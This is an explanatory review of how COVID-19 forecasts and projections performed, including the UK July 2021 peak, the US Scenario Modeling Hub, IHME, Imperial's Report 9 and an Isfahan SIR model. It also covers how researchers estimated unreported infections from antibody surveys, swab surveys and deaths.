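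Public statements were more definite. Health secretary Sajid Javid warned in early July that cases could approach 100,000 a day, according to The Irish Times' *Steep fall in UK coronavirus positives reason for scientific cheer*. On 18 July, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London told the BBC that 100,000 cases a day was "almost certain" and that they might reach 200,000. He said the best projections put the peak between August and mid-September, according to the BBC's *Covid: UK faces a difficult summer*. The Herald reported that he also cautioned that it was "very difficult to say for certain" and said school holidays would probably reduce contact between teenagers.

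Reported cases had peaked the day before, at 54,674, according to The New Daily (2021). Ferguson's figure was a reasonable extension of the trend, because at the 3% to 7% daily growth that SPI-M-O had estimated for England, cases would have passed 100,000 in 9 to 20 days. Instead they fell to 24,950 on Monday 26 July, 38% below the previous Monday's 39,950, according to *Falling Covid Cases Are Welcome Surprise for U.K. Scientists* (Ashton, 2021). A week later there were 22,287.

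Neither the European hub's ensemble nor people using their own judgement predicted the peak. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran a public forecasting contest from 24 May to 16 August 2021, which they report in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024). Ninety people took part, 21 of them self-described experts, and a typical week had 17 participants. They could forecast cases directly or the reproduction number, which a renewal model then converted into cases.

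The hub ensemble and the human forecasters predicted too few cases while cases were rising. They then overshot the peak and kept predicting far too many cases for the next three weeks. The table compares their two-week-ahead case forecasts, with each WIS divided by the hub ensemble's.

| Forecast | WIS ratio, ordinary scale | WIS ratio, logarithmic scale | Counts inside 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
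| Hub ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69% |
| All human forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Direct human forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 69% |
| Human forecasts of the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 62% |

The ranking depends on whether the scores are ordinary or logarithmic because the hub ensemble tended to predict fewer cases. This improved its ordinary score after the peak but worsened its logarithmic score during the rise. Forecasts made on 19 July for the week ending 31 July had an especially large effect on the ordinary scores.

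News of restrictions may have helped human forecasters in Germany in 2020. In Britain in July 2021, news that restrictions were about to end may have pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction. The British results cover only 13 weekly forecasts, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier finding that people forecast cases better than models. The comparison was also not fully independent, because the hub ensemble included the combined human forecast and the researchers made 22% of the human forecasts themselves.

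When cases fell after their peak, forecasters expected deaths to fall too, but deaths kept rising into September. Vaccination, Delta and the changing age of patients had altered the relationship between cases and deaths, so recent cases predicted deaths less reliably than before.

Scientists disagreed at the time about why cases fell, suggesting the end of the European football championship, warm weather and school holidays. Keeling and colleagues later concluded that people had mixed much more during the tournament and much less afterwards, partly because of the "pingdemic", a surge of alerts from the contact-tracing app telling people to isolate. But they inferred how cautious people were largely from the course of the epidemic, so their estimates are better evidence that transmission fell than of why it fell. None of the Warwick group's scenarios from early July included the rise or the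 fall in mixing.

A random swab survey suggests that the turn had begun earlier in London. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* (Eales, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the reproduction number there fell from 1.56 on 16 June to 0.88 on 12 July, a week before restrictions ended. The July estimate had a range of 0.63 to 1.21, so even a survey that did not depend on who sought a test could not confirm that infections in London were falling.

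## Did projections made months ahead come true?

Some projections stayed accurate for a few months, but few did for longer. The largest US effort was more accurate than assuming cases would stay level, but in half of its rounds a variant that no scenario had anticipated became dominant. Some early projections failed much sooner. One influential US model often got the next day's deaths wrong, and the worst scenario for an Iranian province was only about half as bad as what happened.

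### Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

A projection can miss because its assumptions never came true or because the model was wrong. To measure how much of the miss the assumptions explain, a team can rerun its model afterwards with the conditions that actually occurred:

actual count / projection = (rerun / projection) × (actual count / rerun)

The error in the assumptions is the rerun divided by the projection, and the error in the model is the actual count divided by the rerun.

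Suppose a team projects 10,000 cases a week in six months' time if 80% of people get vaccinated. Only 70% do, and health authorities report 18,000 cases. When the team reruns the model with 70%, it gives 15,000. The wrong assumption accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the model for a factor of 1.2. If authorities had reported 10,000 cases instead, the original projection would have matched that figure only because the model's error cancelled out the error in the vaccination assumption.

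The distinction between projections and forecasts may matter less over a few weeks. England's modelling groups projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths, assuming that nothing would change except immunity. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) scored these projections as if they were forecasts in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, while acknowledging that the projections were not meant to be forecasts. They considered the difference minimal for November 2021 to December 2022, because England had few legal restrictions left to change. The groups looked no more than six weeks ahead because accuracy fell sharply after that.

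### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the forecast hub, began in December 2020 and projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined the 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four to nine teams.

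Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. From the fourth round on, the hub's main ensemble was a linear pool that averaged the teams' probabilities at each possible count after dropping the highest and lowest.

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether what happened fell between the two assumptions made about each uncertainty. They did not rerun the models. They had data to check 19 of the 28 uncertainties, and the outcome fell between the assumptions for 14 of them. They found no good data on how strictly people followed restrictions, so they could not check those assumptions.

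New variants were the largest source of error in the projections. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The scenarios were about five weeks old when the hub published its results. The hub never released one additional round because Omicron emerged before publication.

To judge the models separately from the scenarios' assumptions, Howerton and colleagues dropped every week after an unanticipated variant passed 50% of infections nationally. From the rest, they kept only the scenario closest to actual vaccination and variant data, or two scenarios if they could not tell which was closer. For example, a 26-week round with four scenarios has 104 combinations of scenario and week, but only 16 count if an unanticipated variant passes 50% after week 16 and one scenario fits best. Across all rounds, 31%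 of the combinations remained.

The table gives the ensemble's results for reported cases in those weeks.

| Measure | Result for cases |
|---|---|
| Counts inside the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% |
| Counts inside the median individual model's 95% interval | 40% |
| Ensemble WIS ÷ WIS of a flat line from the start of the round | 0.54 |
| Ensemble WIS ÷ WIS of the forecast hub's four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 |

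The ensemble's intervals missed 21% of the counts, about four times as many as they should have, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing coverage as "near target levels". The intervals were still far more reliable than those of a typical single model.

The ensemble had 46% less error than the flat line, but that line stayed fixed for months while the epidemic changed. A flat line redrawn every week, like the forecast hub's baseline, is much harder to beat. The ensemble's error also varied widely, from 0.14 times the flat line's in the best round to 3.33 times in the worst. The four-week-ahead forecasts did better overall, mainly because they could use newer data for most of the period. Choosing the closest scenario afterwards also makes the projections look more accurate, since anyone using them at the time had four to choose from.

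If the models had been sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons across rounds and outcomes. In the other 18, the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, as in the vaccination example.

The ensemble was also poor at predicting rises, identifying 24% of the increases in cases, hospitalizations and deaths combined. It correctly classified 43% of all weeks as rising, flat or falling, compared with 33% for random guesses.

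The ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the 2021 Delta wave, even though two rounds of projections had assumed a realistic range for Delta's transmissibility. Its scores were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour during the early-summer lull.

Projections for the first Omicron wave were much better. The hub already had data from South Africa, and the ensemble's case projections were more accurate than even the four-week-ahead forecasts. The next round of projections was poor again. The teams had agreed on how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but some models were very sensitive to exactly how it declined to that level.

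Later rounds included hypothetical variants that could evade immunity, so a new variant no longer made every scenario obsolete. By June 2023 the hub was projecting two years ahead, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

Scenarios can also help compare policies. Two of the hub's rounds informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range. The projected difference between the scenarios with and without a broad booster campaign mattered most for that decision. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so researchers cannot check the difference directly against later counts.

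### The first IHME model

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) began publishing daily projections of deaths and hospital needs for each US state, up to four months ahead. The first version fitted a curve to recorded deaths instead of simulating transmission. White House officials cited it at press conferences.

The IHME model's next-day predictions are a good test of the model itself, because a change in policy or behaviour takes weeks to affect deaths. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these predictions with recorded deaths from 30 March to 2 April. Depending on the day, recorded deaths fell outside the 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states, when this should have happened in about 5%. The errors also changed direction. Deaths were below the interval in 47% of states on 30 March and above it in 51% on 31 March.

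After IHME's April revisions, the actual figures fell inside the next-day prediction intervals for 74% to 100% of states. But the intervals had become much wider, and Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central estimates. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and the share of states inside them fell to 45%.

*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested how well IHME and three other models predicted daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. Only 10.2% of all predictions came within 10% of the recorded number. For predictions up to two weeks ahead, the recorded number fell outside IHME's 95% intervals 45.7% of the time in March, 26% in April and 47.4% after the May revision. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory had the most reliable intervals, but it started on 16 April, after officials had made the main decisions.

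Predicting a daily death count to within 10% is hard because the counts were erratic. Five data sources disagreed about New York's daily deaths, and one recorded a negative number for 19 April. Some of the error in the central estimates is therefore excusable, but a 95% interval should have been wide enough to allow for noisy data.

IHME's projections of intensive-care beds were also poor. Those made between 25 and 31 March were too high for 1 April, and their intervals did not include the actual number, even though they were roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April the projections were too low, and late that month the model projected that New York would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May.

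Chin and colleagues connect the expected bed shortage to a state directive of 25 March, under which hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes. They consider many of the later nursing-home deaths avoidable, but they did not measure how many resulted from the transfers.

### Imperial College's Report 9

The best-known projection of the pandemic came from Imperial College London's Report 9, published in March 2020. Its model projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody responded to the epidemic and 20,000 with strong measures, according to *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020).

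People and governments did respond, so the actual number of deaths can neither confirm nor refute the 510,000. A rough calculation can show whether it was plausible. Recchia and colleagues' figures imply about 11.8 deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK in 2020. At that rate, 510,000 deaths would require about 43 million infections, or two thirds of the population. In an SIR model, the share z of people infected by the end of an unchecked epidemic satisfies

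R₀ = −ln(1 − z) / z

For z = 2/3, this gives an R₀ of about 1.65. Most early estimates for COVID-19 were above 2, so a projection that two-thirds of people would be infected was not unreasonably high for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop. It may still have been too high. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that a model overstates how many people become infected if it assumes that everyone mixes equally, as the SIR formula does.

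The condition was unrealistic, because many people would have become more cautious even without a government order. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends such figures as explicit worst cases, calculated without interventions, but accepts that modellers could be asked to say plainly that the worst case will never occur.

The lower figure, 20,000, proved too optimistic. The UK recorded 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020, almost four times as many. This comparison is also rough, because the government tightened and relaxed its measures in ways that no single scenario described.

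### An SIR model for Isfahan

A model can also fail when it makes the most pessimistic reasonable assumptions about policy. In *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic*, Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues (2021) fitted an SIR model to hospital admissions in Isfahan province, Iran, from 14 February to 11 April 2020. They then projected three scenarios for the province's 4.6 million people.

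| Scenario | R₀ from 28 April | Total hospital patients | Projected end of epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: strict distancing | 1.0050 | 12,969 | 10 June |
| Feasible: some closures | 1.0095 | 14,902 | 18 July |
| Bad: return to normal life | 1.0165 | 22,175 | 15 August |

The feasible scenario matched daily admissions until mid-June. A larger wave began in July, although a second peak had been unlikely in the model even under the bad scenario. By 22 October the total had reached 43,293, nearly twice the worst projection.

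In an SIR epidemic, infections stop growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the virus. With the model's R₀ of 1.0165, that share is only 1.6%, so the model projected that the epidemic was nearly over when about 98% of people were still susceptible.

Such a low R₀ also implies an impossible infectious period. Early in an SIR epidemic,

growth rate = γ × (R₀ − 1)

where 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. If infections double every week, the growth rate is about 0.1 a day. With an R₀ of 1.0165, γ would have to be about 6 a day, so people would be infectious for only four hours. A standard SIR model can explain an early slowdown only by running out of susceptible people. Moein and colleagues allowed R₀ to change over time, but they kept it so close to 1 that the model still ran out of them far too early.

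Moein and colleagues suggest other reasons for the miss, including social gatherings, travel from neighbouring areas and reinfection. Gatherings could well have started the July wave. Reinfection is less likely, given their own assumption that 21% of infected people need hospital care. At that rate, 43,293 patients would mean that only about 4.5% of the province had been infected by late October.

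Similar failures occurred elsewhere. One extended SIR model projected that Italy's epidemic would end in August 2020 with 182,051 infections, but a second wave took the total above 700,000.

### Can a model see six months ahead?

In *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast* (2023), Yang and Shaman tested three ways to improve predictions up to 26 weeks ahead. They made retrospective predictions for ten US states from July 2020 to September 2022, except for a gap in autumn 2021 before Omicron.

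Yang and Shaman's model runs many simulated epidemics with slightly different starting conditions. Some runs produce a large outbreak too early, which leaves too few susceptible people for a later wave. To limit this, they pulled the simulations towards their average, a step they call deflation. The best setting multiplied the variance between simulations by 0.9. If three simulations have 40%, 60% and 80% of people susceptible, one step changes these to about 41%, 60% and 79%.

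They also added rules for new variants. The model slightly raised both susceptibility and transmissibility after a large local wave, and at times of year when large waves were likely somewhere in the world. It did not predict particular variants. The third change was a seasonal effect calculated from local temperature and humidity.

The table shows how often the central prediction for cases fell within 25% of the reported number or within one week of the actual peak.

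| Prediction for cases | Without the changes | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly count, 1–8 weeks ahead | 26% | 38% |
| Weekly count, 9–16 weeks ahead | 4% | 20% |
| Weekly count, 17–26 weeks ahead | 1% | 16% |
| Week of the peak | 24% | 42% |
| Height of the peak | 20% | 40% |
| Total over 26 weeks | 7% | 33% |

Deflation helped most at long range. The variant rules made little difference in the winter of 2020–21, before the major variants spread, but greatly improved case predictions during the Delta wave. The seasonal effect helped from mid-October to mid-April but made predictions worse in the summers of 2021 and 2022, when variants caused waves outside the usual season.

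These are large gains from a very low starting point. The test was also easier than real forecasting because the model used later data on people's movements and vaccination, and later estimates of the share of infections detected. Even with that help, five out of six central predictions for weeks 17 to 26 were off by more than 25%. Yang and Shaman also wrote their variant rules after seeing the waves they tested them on.

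A real-time prediction made in October 2022 had neither advantage. In all ten states, total reported cases over the next six months were within the middle 50% of the predicted range. Well-calibrated ranges would contain the total in about five states, so these may have been too wide, although one season is not enough to be sure. The model predicted too few deaths in half of the states.

A long-range model for the UK also had mixed results. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* reports that the model's earlier projections of deaths were too low by a factor of two, but those for the year to October 2024 were within 20%.

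### Had forecasting failed?

In June 2020 John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and two statisticians, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, said that COVID-19 forecasting had largely failed. They blamed poor data, unrealistic assumptions, groupthink and secrecy about methods, among other causes. They included a forecast by one of the three among the failures. Cripps and Tanner had worked on both tests of the IHME model, and Ioannidis had worked on the New York test.

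One of their examples is New York, where officials feared needing 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April 2020, hospitals had 18,569 COVID-19 patients. Infections had been doubling nearly every three days when officials made the projection. At that rate, 18,569 patients become 140,000 in about nine days, so a small error in predicting when growth would stop was enough to produce the whole difference.

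A Massachusetts General Hospital model projected more than 23,000 deaths if Georgia reopened. Ioannidis and colleagues compared this with 896 deaths in the following month, but the projection they quote gives a month for lifting restrictions and no date for the deaths. They also list a June statement by Ashish Jha of Harvard that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. They left the outcome open, and the country did pass 200,000 that month.

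They picked their own examples, which show that some influential projections were badly wrong but not how often forecasts failed. Later evaluations of many models are better evidence of that. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of models did no better than assuming constant case counts, which is close to the state-level result of Lopez and colleagues. But "failed" is too broad a verdict, because ensembles were useful one week ahead and death forecasts were useful for longer.

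Forecasts were often too low as well as too high. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* notes that some early models predicted millions of US deaths within months, while others predicted that the pandemic would end by May 2020. IHME first projected too many intensive-care beds and later too few, and when cases were rising, the hubs' teams usually predicted too few.

### Taleb's objection to single numbers

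Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, thought both the forecasters and their critics were asking the wrong question. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that Taleb rejected single-number forecasts as a basis for decisions, while Ioannidis saw forecasts as necessary but unreliable.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that deaths from pandemics follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In its simplest form, the chance that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths kills more than x people is

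probability = (1,000 / x)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. Using 72 historical epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb had estimated that α is below 1. If α is 0.5, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare, and 3% of these epidemics kill more than a million people. Each tenfold increase in deaths then adds more to the average than the one before, so the average is infinite. In practice, the world's population limits the number of deaths, but the average still depends almost entirely on the few worst epidemics, and past data provide little information about it.

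Taleb and colleagues add that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected size of an epidemic. If cases are equally likely to grow by 3% or 7% a day for eight weeks, they would multiply by about 5 or about 44, an average of about 25. A forecaster who used the middle rate of 5% would predict that cases would multiply by only about 15.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers already use full probability distributions. They also object that historians mostly recorded the worst epidemics, which would make the tail look fatter than it is. Taleb and colleagues answer that they deliberately studied large events, and that their estimate barely changes when they leave out some of the 72 epidemics. That test cannot show how unrecorded epidemics would change the estimate, but the estimate depends mainly on the largest epidemics, which historians are least likely to have missed.

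The forecasting record supports Taleb's case against single-number forecasts, especially those made months ahead. Ranges did not solve the problem, since IHME's intervals and most of the hubs' were too narrow. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that single-number forecasts are close to useless but warned that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard.

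Cases can still be forecast a week ahead despite the fat tail, which describes how much pandemics differ from one another. A one-week forecast starts from a known virus, a recent count and infections that have mostly already happened. On average, the hubs' one-week intervals for cases were fairly reliable.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do. Taleb and colleagues wanted early action, such as quarantine for travellers, masks and limits on superspreading events, because infections multiply during the wait for better data. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted a short lockdown while little was known, but argued that anyone planning for an extreme death toll from COVID-19 must also consider extreme harms from a long lockdown. Forecast scores are a reason for caution about both sides' numbers, including the 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025 that Ioannidis and colleagues cite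 as a possible result of lockdown, which is also a projection made years ahead. Forecast scores can't be used to work out how much to spend on avoiding a rare disaster.

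## How many infections went unreported?

In early March 2020, the official US count probably included only 1–2% of infections. It included about a third of new infections by the following winter and more than 40% in the summer of 2021, before home tests helped lower the share again. These figures are estimates because nobody could count infections directly. Researchers estimated infections by testing blood for antibodies, swabbing random samples of people, working back from deaths or scaling up the case count, and their results sometimes differed by a factor of two or more.

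### Testing blood for antibodies

A serosurvey tests blood samples for antibodies, which usually remain for months after an infection, even in people who never felt ill. The result depends on two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative. If p is the share of samples that test positive, Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the correction as

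share infected = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 2% of samples test positive, and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.5%. After correcting for test errors, the share of people who have had the virus is 0.005 / 0.835, or about 0.6%. In a sample of 10,000 people, about 60 have had the virus, and 51 of them test positive, but 149 of the 9,940 people who never had it also test positive. About three quarters of the positive results are false, and a researcher who used the uncorrected 2% would estimate more than three times the actual number of infections.

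The table shows how much the corrected share depends on specificity, with sensitivity still at 85%.

| Specificity | Corrected share if 2% test positive | Corrected share if 20% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | 21.7% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| 99.5% | 1.8% | 23.1% |

Serosurveys are much more reliable in places where many people have had the virus. In New York City, an estimated 19.9% of people had antibodies by early May 2020, while 2.1% were confirmed cases, according to *COVID-19 Serological Tests*. This means about 11% of infections were reported, and a small error in the test's specificity would barely change that figure. The same review gives an antibody estimate of 4.65% for Los Angeles County, or 367,000 adults, compared with 8,430 confirmed cases. This implies that only 2.3% of infections were reported, but false positives could account for a much larger share of the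 4.65% than of New York's 19.9%.

### The Santa Clara study

The best-known dispute over false positives concerned a study in Santa Clara County, California. On 3 and 4 April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 residents for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), the team, which included John Ioannidis, weighted the sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postal code, then corrected for test errors. They estimated that 2.49% to 4.16% of residents had been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people, which was 50 to 85 times the 956 reported cases.

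The study mattered because, for the same number of deaths, more infections meant a lower risk of death for each infected person. Bendavid and colleagues calculated that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, whereas estimates from places with larger outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

The study estimated the test's specificity from 401 samples known to be free of the virus. Of these, 399 tested negative, a specificity of 99.5%, which would make about 17 of the study's 50 positive results false. But with so few samples, the true specificity could plausibly have been as low as 98.3%. At 98.5%, testing 3,330 people who had never had the virus would produce about 50 positive results, as many as the study found.

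Gelman and Carpenter recalculated the share infected to allow for this uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%. They then added the further accuracy studies from Bendavid and colleagues' revision and let the test's accuracy vary between studies. The interval became 0.1% to 2.1%, or roughly 2 to 42 infections per reported case. Neither interval is adjusted for the makeup of the sample. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) points out that intervals like these hold only if the test's false positive rate was close to 0.5%.

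Recruiting participants through Facebook advertisements was another problem, because people who suspected that they had had COVID-19 had a reason to volunteer for a free antibody test. Weighting raised the positive share from 1.5% to 2.8%, but it could not correct for people's reasons for taking part. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias. They also noted that participants had to be well enough to come to a drive-through site, which could have lowered the estimate.

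Other blood samples from the San Francisco Bay Area suggested fewer infections. In early April, one of 387 hospital patients without respiratory illness and one of 1,000 blood donors tested positive, according to *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*. Patients and donors aren't a random sample of the population either.

*COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), the final version of the Santa Clara study, used 14 assessments of specificity. It estimates that 1.2% of residents had been infected, or 2.8% after weighting. That is about 19 or 44 infections for each of the roughly 1,200 confirmed cases. The county, like other places, had probably missed most of its infections, but the data could not support a multiplier as specific as 50 to 85. A Johns Hopkins review, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County,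 California*, reached a similar conclusion about the original claim.

### When antibodies fade

False positives make an estimate too high, but fading antibodies make it too low. Suppose 20% of people have had the virus, and the test's sensitivity has dropped from 85% to 60% because many of them were infected months ago. With a specificity of 98.5%, 13.2% of samples test positive. A researcher who still assumes a sensitivity of 85% would estimate that only 14% of people had been infected.

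How long past infections remain detectable depends on the antibody test. García-Carreras, Hitchings and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for assay performance when estimating the temporal dynamics in SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence*, examined the CDC's national antibody surveys, which relied mainly on tests made by Abbott and Roche. They estimated that the Abbott test stopped detecting a typical infection after 19 to 31 weeks, but found no clear evidence that detection declined over time with the Roche test.

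In May 2021 the surveys found antibodies in 13% of people in New York and 32% in New Jersey, although the two states had had similar epidemics. At the time, the CDC's laboratories used the Abbott test for New York and the Roche test for New Jersey. After García-Carreras and colleagues corrected for the difference in tests, the gap never exceeded six percentage points. The choice of test may not explain all of the original difference, because the New York survey had also begun to take more samples from outside New York City, and the first wave had been worst in the city.

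In July 2021, the corrected estimate of the share of people infected was at least ten percentage points higher than the survey figure in 17 states. Nationally, the difference was never more than five points.

*How to detect and reduce potential sources of biases in studies* explains that a decline in the share of people with antibodies is a warning sign, because the number of people who have ever been infected cannot fall in a closed population. Researchers can correct for fading antibodies by using a test sensitivity that matches the time since the local wave, and *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 seroassay sensitivity* provides estimates for 50 tests. Researchers can also overcorrect. *Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys* (Kadelka, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) reduced an earlier estimate of the share of people ever infected in Manaus, Brazil,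 from 76% to 47.6%.

### Swabbing a random sample

A random swab survey tests for the virus itself, so it measures how many people are infected at the time of the test. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics and the REACT study, which produced the estimates for London in July 2021, regularly tested random samples of people whether or not they had symptoms. People who declined to take part may still have differed from those who agreed.

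To compare such a survey with daily case counts, researchers have to convert current infections into new ones. If the number of infections is fairly steady,

new infections per day = people who would test positive / average days a person tests positive

Suppose 1% of a population of 50 million would test positive. If people test positive for 10 days on average, there are 50,000 new infections a day, but if they do so for 14 days, there are about 36,000. With 20,000 reported cases a day, the ascertainment rate is 40% in the first case and 56% in the second. Uncertainty about the duration is therefore a major source of error. Sampling error also matters when infections are rare. A sample of 10,000 people would contain about 100 positives, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% for the share of the population that would test positive.

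For the United States, *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* combines the share of tests that were positive with the reported case rate. Test positivity tends to overstate how common infection is, because people with symptoms are more likely to get tested, while the reported case rate understates it. The paper's model estimates that 1.43% of Americans were infected at the end of 2020 and that more than half of them were undiagnosed.

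### Working back from deaths

Deaths are easier to count than infections, so researchers can use them to estimate how many people were infected. If the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, 100 deaths imply 10,000 infections about three weeks earlier. If it kills 0.5%, they imply 20,000. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the assumed infection fatality rate, which is the share of infected people who die.

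Recchia and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 million UK infections in 2020 assumes about 11.8 deaths per 1,000 infections. At 9 deaths per 1,000, the estimate would be 8.4 million. Unreported deaths are another source of error. The CDC estimated that the United States reported about 76% of its COVID-19 deaths up to September 2021, so estimating infections from the official death count without correcting for this would give a figure about 24% too low.

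The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used deaths in a slightly different way, which *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* describes. Its researchers assumed that 1.4% of people with symptoms die, and attributed any higher death rate among reported cases to missed infections. After adjusting for the delay between a case report and a death, they calculated

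share of symptomatic infections reported = 1.4% / deaths per reported case

If 7% of a country's reported cases die, the method estimates that the country is reporting one symptomatic infection in five. The method doesn't adjust for age, so it overestimates the share of infections reported in young populations, where fewer infected people die.

Our World in Data's *How epidemiological models of COVID-19 help us estimate the true number* (2020) compares this model with three others at the US peak in late July 2020.

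| Model | Assumption about deaths | Infections per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | Fatality rate based on the Diamond Princess cruise ship and New Zealand | About 2 |
| London School | 1.4% of people with symptoms die | About 2 |
| Imperial College London | Fatality rates by age from China and Europe, about 0.6% to 1% there overall | Nearly 3 |
| Youyang Gu | Fatality rate of 0.2% to 0.4% in most of the US and Europe | More than 6 |

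Differences in the assumed fatality rate probably explain most of the disagreement. Halving the rate doubles the estimated infections, and Gu assumed a rate about a third to a half as high as the others. The London School's rate is equivalent to 0.7% of all infections if half of infected people have no symptoms, as Our World in Data assumed.

Antibody surveys from that summer fall between the extremes. The American Hospital Association's *Study: Early SARS-CoV-2 infections far exceeded diagnosed cases* reports a national survey that found 4.8 undiagnosed infections for every diagnosed case among US adults by July 2020, or almost six infections per case. In King County, Washington, the ratio was about five by August, according to *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA*. Both ratios are cumulative and include the spring, when testing was much scarcer, so the ratio at the July peak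 was probably lower and Gu's figure looks too high.

Estimates from deaths and from antibodies are not fully independent. Researchers usually calculate the fatality rate by dividing deaths by the number of infections estimated from a serosurvey, so a biased serosurvey also biases the estimates based on deaths. Using Santa Clara's fatality rate of 0.12% instead of 1% would have produced an estimate of about eight times as many infections from the same deaths.

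### The United States from 2020 to 2022

Until 27 February 2020, US testing criteria covered only close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently been to China. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) estimated how many infections the country had missed by 12 March, the day before it declared a national emergency. They simulated infections arriving from abroad and spreading locally, and calibrated the model to the 39 deaths from local transmission.

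The median estimate was 108,689 local infections, but only 1,514 cases were reported, or about 1.4%. The 95% interval was very wide, from about 1,000 to 14 million infections, mainly because a small difference in the reproduction number compounds over ten weeks. Still, the total passed 10,000 in 82.5% of the simulations, so serious underreporting was likely.

Perkins and colleagues also estimated the daily chance of detecting a symptomatic infection. It fell to 1.5% on 24 February, as infections grew faster than testing, and stayed below 10% for about a month. By 12 March it had risen to about 18%. The cumulative share of infections reported was much lower because it included asymptomatic infections and those too recent to have been reported.

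Testing then expanded quickly. By 18 April the United States had 721,245 confirmed cases and an estimated 6.5 million infections, according to *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*. By that estimate, testing had confirmed 11% of infections, although the paper's range of 3 to 20 infections per confirmed case puts the share between 5% and 33%.

A widely used estimate of 13% comes from Reese, Iuliano and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated incidence of COVID-19 illness and hospitalization*, a CDC study of the period from 27 February to 30 September 2020. They started with 6.9 million confirmed symptomatic cases and scaled them up for people who didn't seek care, didn't get a test or had a false negative result:

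- About 14% of the cases, or 1 million, had been in hospital. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.4 million hospital patients.
- Multiplying the other 5.9 million cases by 7.1 gives about 42 million milder illnesses.
- Adding asymptomatic infections, about 15% of the total, gives 52.9 million infections.

The uncertainty interval for infections implies that the share of infections that were reported was between 10% and 16%. Reese and colleagues counted asymptomatic cases among infections but left them out of the reported total, so 13% is slightly too low even if everything else is right. Their data on who sought care came from volunteers who described their symptoms on two websites. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) still cites their estimate to show that cases rarely include all infections.

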